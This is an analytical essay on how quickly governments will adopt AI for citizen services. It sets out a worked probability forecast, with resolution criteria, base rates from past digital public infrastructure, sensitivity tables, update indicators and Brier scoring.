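### The case for slower spread

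In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing argument. They separate progress in AI models from the building of useful products, the first use of those products, and the changes in organisations, habits and law that allow people to use them well. They argue that the last stage can go only as fast as institutions change and is likely to take decades, especially where errors are dangerous. Their argument does not depend on AI being weak, so the rapid progress of models since 2025 does not refute it.

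They also criticise the comparison with PCs for ignoring how many hours people use each technology and how much more a PC cost. The researchers' own figures partly support this criticism. In late 2024, workers used generative AI in only 1 to 7 per cent of work hours. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90 per cent of users now use it every week but only a quarter use it every day.

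Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". They asked American workers which of their main tasks they used generative AI for. Four in five detailed occupations had adoption above 20 per cent, but only one in six exceeded 70 per cent, and no individual task exceeded that level. Clerical and administrative staff used it less than predictions of its usefulness for their work would suggest. The researchers think modest technical skills, compliance rules and worries about private data may explain this. Government offices do a great deal of clerical work under such rules, so a forecaster should not apply the average for all workers to a benefits office.

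Brookings documents obstacles to AI adoption inside the US government. The government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and about 1,600 of them mentioned AI. Many of the specialists it hired after 2023 were still on probation, and therefore easy to dismiss, when the Trump administration cut the workforce in 2025. Officials who had successfully expanded a pilot told Brookings they needed a supervisor who explicitly gave them room to experiment.

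Brazil's minister for public service innovation, Esther Dweck, described a similar caution on the panel that followed Nilekani's talk. Government buyers look for the lowest price and the lowest risk, and auditors may hold officials responsible for mistakes. Her ministry is trying to buy results instead and let suppliers improve their products over time.

### How each side replies

Nilekani accepts much of the case for slower adoption. At the same summit he called spreading AI "a different ball game" from building models, because it involves policy, negotiation and trust. But he argues that institutions can learn this work from one another. EkStep says that technology accounts for only about 30 per cent of what a project needs to reach scale, and that much of the rest carries over between projects. The article by Kapoor and Lall that explains the underlying framework gives no such percentage,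 so forecasters should not treat the 30 per cent figure as a measurement.

The two sides disagree most clearly about electricity. EkStep argues in its note that factories took roughly fifty years to benefit from electric motors because knowledge was not shared, so each adopter had to work out for itself how to organise around them. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that owners had to redesign whole factories, retrain workers and experiment before the gains appeared. A good manual would spare owners some of the experiments, but they would still have to rebuild their factories. If government offices are like those factories, pathways will shorten launches much more than the years that follow.

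Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply generative AI to more of their tasks, and that people whose jobs include tasks well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. This gives the optimists some support. If workers have to learn to use AI only once, shallow use should deepen with time. But Shankar Maruwada, EkStep's chief executive, and Angela Chitkara see a limit to what individuals can do. They argue in Fortune that Aadhaar spread because a central authority set the standards and took responsibility for trust and risk, while AI pilots stall when users have to judge for themselves whether an answer is safe.

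The evidence for fast adoption is mostly about launches and individual use, while the evidence for delay is mostly about changing how an office works. Forecasters should therefore adjust the DPI record towards faster adoption when predicting weekly staff use. For the share of cases handled with AI, and even more for unreviewed decisions, slower DPI cases such as Aadhaar's fingerprint checks are a better starting point than Pix.

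Amul's assistant will have been running for a year by 11 February 2027, and its use by then could test Nilekani's claim better than its launch did. If Amul publishes how many farmers used it in the previous month, a forecaster can compare the share of farmers using it with MahaVISTAAR's at the same age, and see whether the second and third adopters gained anything beyond an earlier start.

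## A worked forecast, and how to update and score it

The share of cases that AI handles is one of the hardest outcomes to forecast, because almost nobody publishes it. The question here is whether, by the end of 2030, AI will complete more than half the transactions of one nationwide citizen service in an OECD country that has no such service today.

### Settling the question

The forecaster has to name the country and the service, such as registering a change of address. Leaving either open makes "yes" much more likely. If ten countries each had an independent 9 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 61 per cent.

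The rest of the wording could be:

- AI completes a transaction if an AI model takes the request from the first message to the recorded result and no official handles it. Software that follows fixed rules, such as a form that fills itself in from a register, does not count.
- The total covers every channel, including counters, phone calls and post.
- AI must complete more than half of the total in at least one calendar quarter ending by 31 December 2030.
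- The operator's published figures settle the question on 30 June 2031. If it has none, the national audit office's figures do.
- If the service never launched, the answer is no. If it launched but neither body published the figures, the question is void.

America.gov shows why "completes" needs a definition. The US government opened it in September 2026 as a chatbot that draws on more than 29,000 official sources. It cannot file applications yet (The News International, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, 2026), so it would not count. That could change, because the president also ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*, 2026).

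Ukraine's agent does complete transactions. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026), people use it to generate residence records and pay traffic fines. But Ukraine is outside the OECD, and 3 million is the number of people the agent reached, not the share of all records and fines it handled.

South Korea, an OECD member, plans to launch a public AI service on 15 December that will include a chatbot for help with taxation and other government services (AsiaOne, *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*, 2026). If that chatbot can complete transactions, the forecaster should choose a different country that still lacks such a service.

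Citizens' own AI agents complicate the count further. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* collects 84 potential cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI causing a surge in requests to public bodies. Suppose the state's AI completes 40 of every 100 requests, and citizens' agents send 50 more that go to staff. The AI's share of requests falls from 40 to 27 per cent, although it still completes 40.

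### Three probabilities

The calculation separates the chance of success from its speed:

chance of "yes" = chance of launch in time × chance of take-off, given launch × chance of passing half by the end of 2030, given take-off

"Launch in time" means launch by the end of 2028, which leaves two years for growth. "Take-off" means that AI completes a tenth of the transactions within a year of launch. Each probability assumes that the step before it has happened, so the forecaster can multiply them even though the steps depend on one another.

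The forecast has two versions. In the mandated version, the government orders an agency to build the service and makes it the default way to apply. In the optional version, an agency buys a tool from a vendor and people can keep using the old form. Both assume the government has announced its plan by early 2027. For a country with no plan, the forecaster should multiply the forecast by the chance that it makes one. If that chance were 20 per cent, a 9 per cent forecast would fall to about 2 per cent.

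**Launch.** The launch forecast for the mandated service starts from two earlier systems with legal deadlines. Japan's local governments moved 71 per cent of their systems to national standards on time. The EU required every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 (11 per cent) had done so by mid-September. A Latvian official now says that practically no country will meet the deadline, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the European Commission is still working on the certification rules. The midpoint of 11 and 71 is 41 per cent. The forecast raises this to 50 per cent, a judgement based on AI needing no enrolment.

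An optional tool should be easier to launch, since no law has to come first. The AI service for farmers in Maharashtra took nine months. But nearly 60 per cent of US federal AI uses whose stage is known had not got past the pilot. The forecast uses 60 per cent, which is also a judgement.

**Take-off.** Of seven earlier systems with some element of compulsion, five took off: Aadhaar, Italy's SPID, Nigeria's identity number, Pix and Japan's local government cloud. Mexico's CoDi and the online function of Germany's identity card did not. Five in seven is 71 per cent, but well-known systems are more likely to be successes, so the forecast for the mandated service lowers this to 60 per cent.

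Of nine voluntary systems, five took off: M-Pesa, BankID, Swish, UPI and, more slowly, India's Account Aggregator. GOV.UK Verify, the eNaira, DigiLocker and DIKSHA did not. The forecast for the optional tool lowers this 56 per cent success rate to 30 per cent, because people change address only once in several years, whereas they make payments and log in to their banks every week.

The histories help least in forecasting whether adoption will pass half. Pix, the best case, accounted for just over half of Brazil's payments five years after launch. SPID's users grew about fivefold in two years, which suggests that compulsion can be quicker. The forecast gives the mandated service a 30 per cent chance and the optional tool a 10 per cent chance, and both numbers are mostly judgement.

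| | Mandated state service | Optional vendor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Launch by the end of 2028 | 50% | 60% |
| Take-off, given launch | 60% | 30% |
| Passing half by the end of 2030, given take-off | 30% | 10% |
| **Chance of "yes"** | **9%** | **2%** |

A service that launches in 2029 could still succeed. If that had a 20 per cent chance of happening and a 10 per cent chance of passing half after take-off, it would add about one percentage point to the mandated forecast.

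A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of separate steps can make any event look unlikely by listing enough steps. Six steps at 80 per cent each give 26 per cent. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecasting system put the chance of halving US respiratory infections by 2040 at 7 per cent, partly because many requirements all had to be met. That is reasonable if the steps are separate and there is no other way to reach the goal. Three steps are few enough to check against past cases.

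### What common mistakes do to the answer

| Version of the forecast | Mandated | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9% | 2% |
| Leave out systems that never took off | 15% | 6% |
| Also leave out services that never launched | 30% | 10% |
| Mistake enrolment for use | 30% | 18% |
| AI spreads twice as fast after launch | 15% | 3% |
| Launches are also twice as fast | 23% | 5% |

A forecaster who leaves out failures is setting the chances of launch and take-off to 100 per cent. Counting everyone with access as a user would also set the chance of passing half to 100 per cent, because an AI service on phones that people already own is available to most of them on the day it opens.

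In the faster versions, two years count as four years of growth. If the chance of passing half is 30 per cent in each two-year period, the chance over two periods is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent. On an S-shaped curve the second period might add more than the first, so 51 per cent could be too low. Forecasters who expect much more capable AI well before 2030 should start from the faster versions.

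For the mandated service, leaving out the systems that never took off raises the forecast as much as doubling the speed of adoption does. Counting access as use raises it more than either. Disagreements about how fast AI will spread may therefore matter less than whether the forecaster includes the failed systems and separates access from use.

### The range and what drives it

The table below changes one input of the mandated forecast at a time, using the lowest and highest values that seem defensible.

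| Input | Values tried | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30% to 70% | 5% to 13% |
| Take-off | 45% to 75% | 7% to 11% |
| Passing half | 10% to 60% | 3% to 18% |

The forecast depends mainly on the chance of passing half. A reasonable range for the mandated service is 3 to 18 per cent. For the optional tool, varying that chance between 3 and 25 per cent gives a range of about 0.5 to 5 per cent.

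The OECD figures support a low forecast. In the OECD's latest survey, 13 of 36 countries used generative AI to support the design and delivery of public services, but mostly for early ideas, user research or prototypes. However, the survey predates the launches in Ukraine and South Korea.

### Published forecasts

The closest published forecast is much higher. Gartner (2025), a research firm that advises both buyers and sellers of technology, predicts that by 2029 60 per cent of government agencies worldwide will use AI agents to automate over half of their "citizen transactional interactions". It puts the share in 2025 at less than 10 per cent.

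Part of the difference comes from the definition, since an interaction might be a question about an application rather than the application itself. But the forecast also assumes fast growth. Going from 10 to 60 per cent in four years on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent requires a growth rate of 0.65 a year. The OECD counts imply a rate of about 0.20 for countries using AI anywhere in public services, which is far easier than automating half of an agency's interactions.

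Not long before, Gartner (2024) had more cautiously predicted that fewer than 25 per cent of government organisations would have any citizen-facing service using generative AI by 2027, because the organisations feared public failure. If both forecasts were right and covered the same bodies, at least 35 per cent of agencies would have to go from no such service to automating half their interactions in about two years. The forecasts are hard to reconcile, though they use different terms and so do not strictly contradict each other.

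Gartner (2026) also expects at least 80 per cent of governments to use AI agents for routine decisions by 2028, though a government might qualify with one agent in one office. Gartner adds that by 2029, 70 per cent of agencies will require human involvement in all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. AI could still complete most transactions if officials handle only exceptions and appeals, but the answer to the question here would be no if an official must approve every case.

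Other published figures point to slower change:

- IBM, which sells AI to governments, surveyed senior government technology leaders in six countries. They expect AI's share of their IT budgets to rise from almost 8 per cent to more than 13 per cent by 2030. Gartner's forecast needs at least a sixfold rise in the share of agencies. Falling prices could close some of that gap.
- Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collected forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18 per cent of US work hours by 2030. This covers the whole economy, and assisting with work is a lower bar than completing it.
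- Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that governments normally adopt technology slowly and that AI looks no different so far.

Forecasters should check what a panel was asked before using its numbers. The panel's experts predicted what share of the panel would pick a "rapid" AI scenario in 2030. The panel's first report gave the resulting figure, 23 per cent, as the chance of that scenario by 2030. The organisers corrected the wording after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

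Forecasting platforms have asked about government AI mostly through spending. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ran a question on US contracts with a tight resolution rule, which named Bloomberg Government as the source, used that company's classification of AI contracts, and specified calendar years. But contracts are a poor substitute for transactions as a measure of adoption. Forethought puts the Department of Defense's share of federal AI contracts at 70 to 90 per cent, so total spending mostly reflects military spending.

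The British government has published scenarios instead. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* updates a 2023 set because AI had changed so much in the meantime. Scenarios help officials test policies, but nobody can score them for accuracy the way they can score a probability.

Giving Gartner's higher forecast of 60 per cent a tenth of the weight would raise the mandated forecast from 9 to 14 per cent, which is still inside the range. More weight is hard to justify because Gartner's announcement gives no method.

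### Indicators to watch

Each piece of news should change one input, and the forecaster can then multiply again. All the changes below are judgement.

| News | Input that changes | Mandated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The government repeats its plan but sets no date | None | Stays at 9% |
| The country's share of AI uses past pilot rises from 40% to 60% | Launch, 50% to 60% | 11% |
| The agency publishes audited results, and AI makes no more errors than staff | Passing half, 30% to 40% | 12% |
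| A new law sets a date for closing the old form | Passing half, 30% to 50% | 15% |
| The service launches and completes transactions | Launch, to 100% | 18% |
| It handles a tenth of transactions within a year | Take-off, to 100% | 30% |
| It launches but handles under 2% after a year | Launch, to 100%; take-off, 60% to 20% | 6% |
| A new rule makes an official approve every case | Passing half, to almost zero | Under 1% |

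The transaction count changes the forecast most because it measures the outcome directly. The share of uses past pilot is a weaker signal because it covers everything from translation tools to fraud checks. Brookings found contractors involved in 72 per cent of the US uses in full operation but only about half of those not yet deployed. A signed contract may therefore be a better sign that an optional tool will launch than a successful in-house pilot.

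Procurement rules matter less than their prominence in policy debates suggests. Only 21 of 36 OECD countries offer central support for buying AI. If the country in question began offering this support, and the chance of launching the optional tool rose from 60 to 70 per cent, the forecast would still round to 2 per cent. An order making the tool the default way to apply would raise it to 9 per cent, the forecast for a mandated tool.

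Few OECD countries measure the impact of their AI, so a question about transactions could easily end up void for lack of published figures. Before opening such a question, the forecaster should ask the agency whether it will publish them.

The wording should also stay fixed between updates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes repeating a question from its expert panel's first round in 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating the question shows how opinions have changed, which a new question could not do.

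### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 30 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.3 − 1)², which is 0.49. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.09. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

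Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 9 per cent and reports it can expect a score of about 0.082. Rounding down to zero would worsen the expected score to 0.09, because the event happens about one time in eleven. The difference is small, so a single question is weak evidence of anyone's skill.

On a leaderboard in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, the top forecaster had answered 21 questions, but each of the next nine had answered three or fewer, so some of those nine may have been lucky. Platforms also calculate the score differently. Some add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which turns 0.49 into 0.98, so scores from two sites may not be comparable.

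A forecaster who updates should be scored on every forecast, weighted by how long it stood. Suppose the mandated forecast stays at 9 per cent for two years, rises to 18 per cent for a year after launch, and stands at 30 per cent for the last year. If the answer is yes, the weighted average score is 0.70, which is worse than the 0.49 for the last forecast alone.

A forecaster could learn more by asking the same question about ten countries that have each ordered such a service. The table compares a forecast of 9 per cent for every country with one of 60 per cent, which is what Gartner's forecast would imply if agencies and services behaved alike.

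| Countries where AI passes half | Average score at 9% | Average score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The 9 per cent forecast would score better than the 60 per cent forecast if three or fewer countries reached that level, and worse if four or more did.
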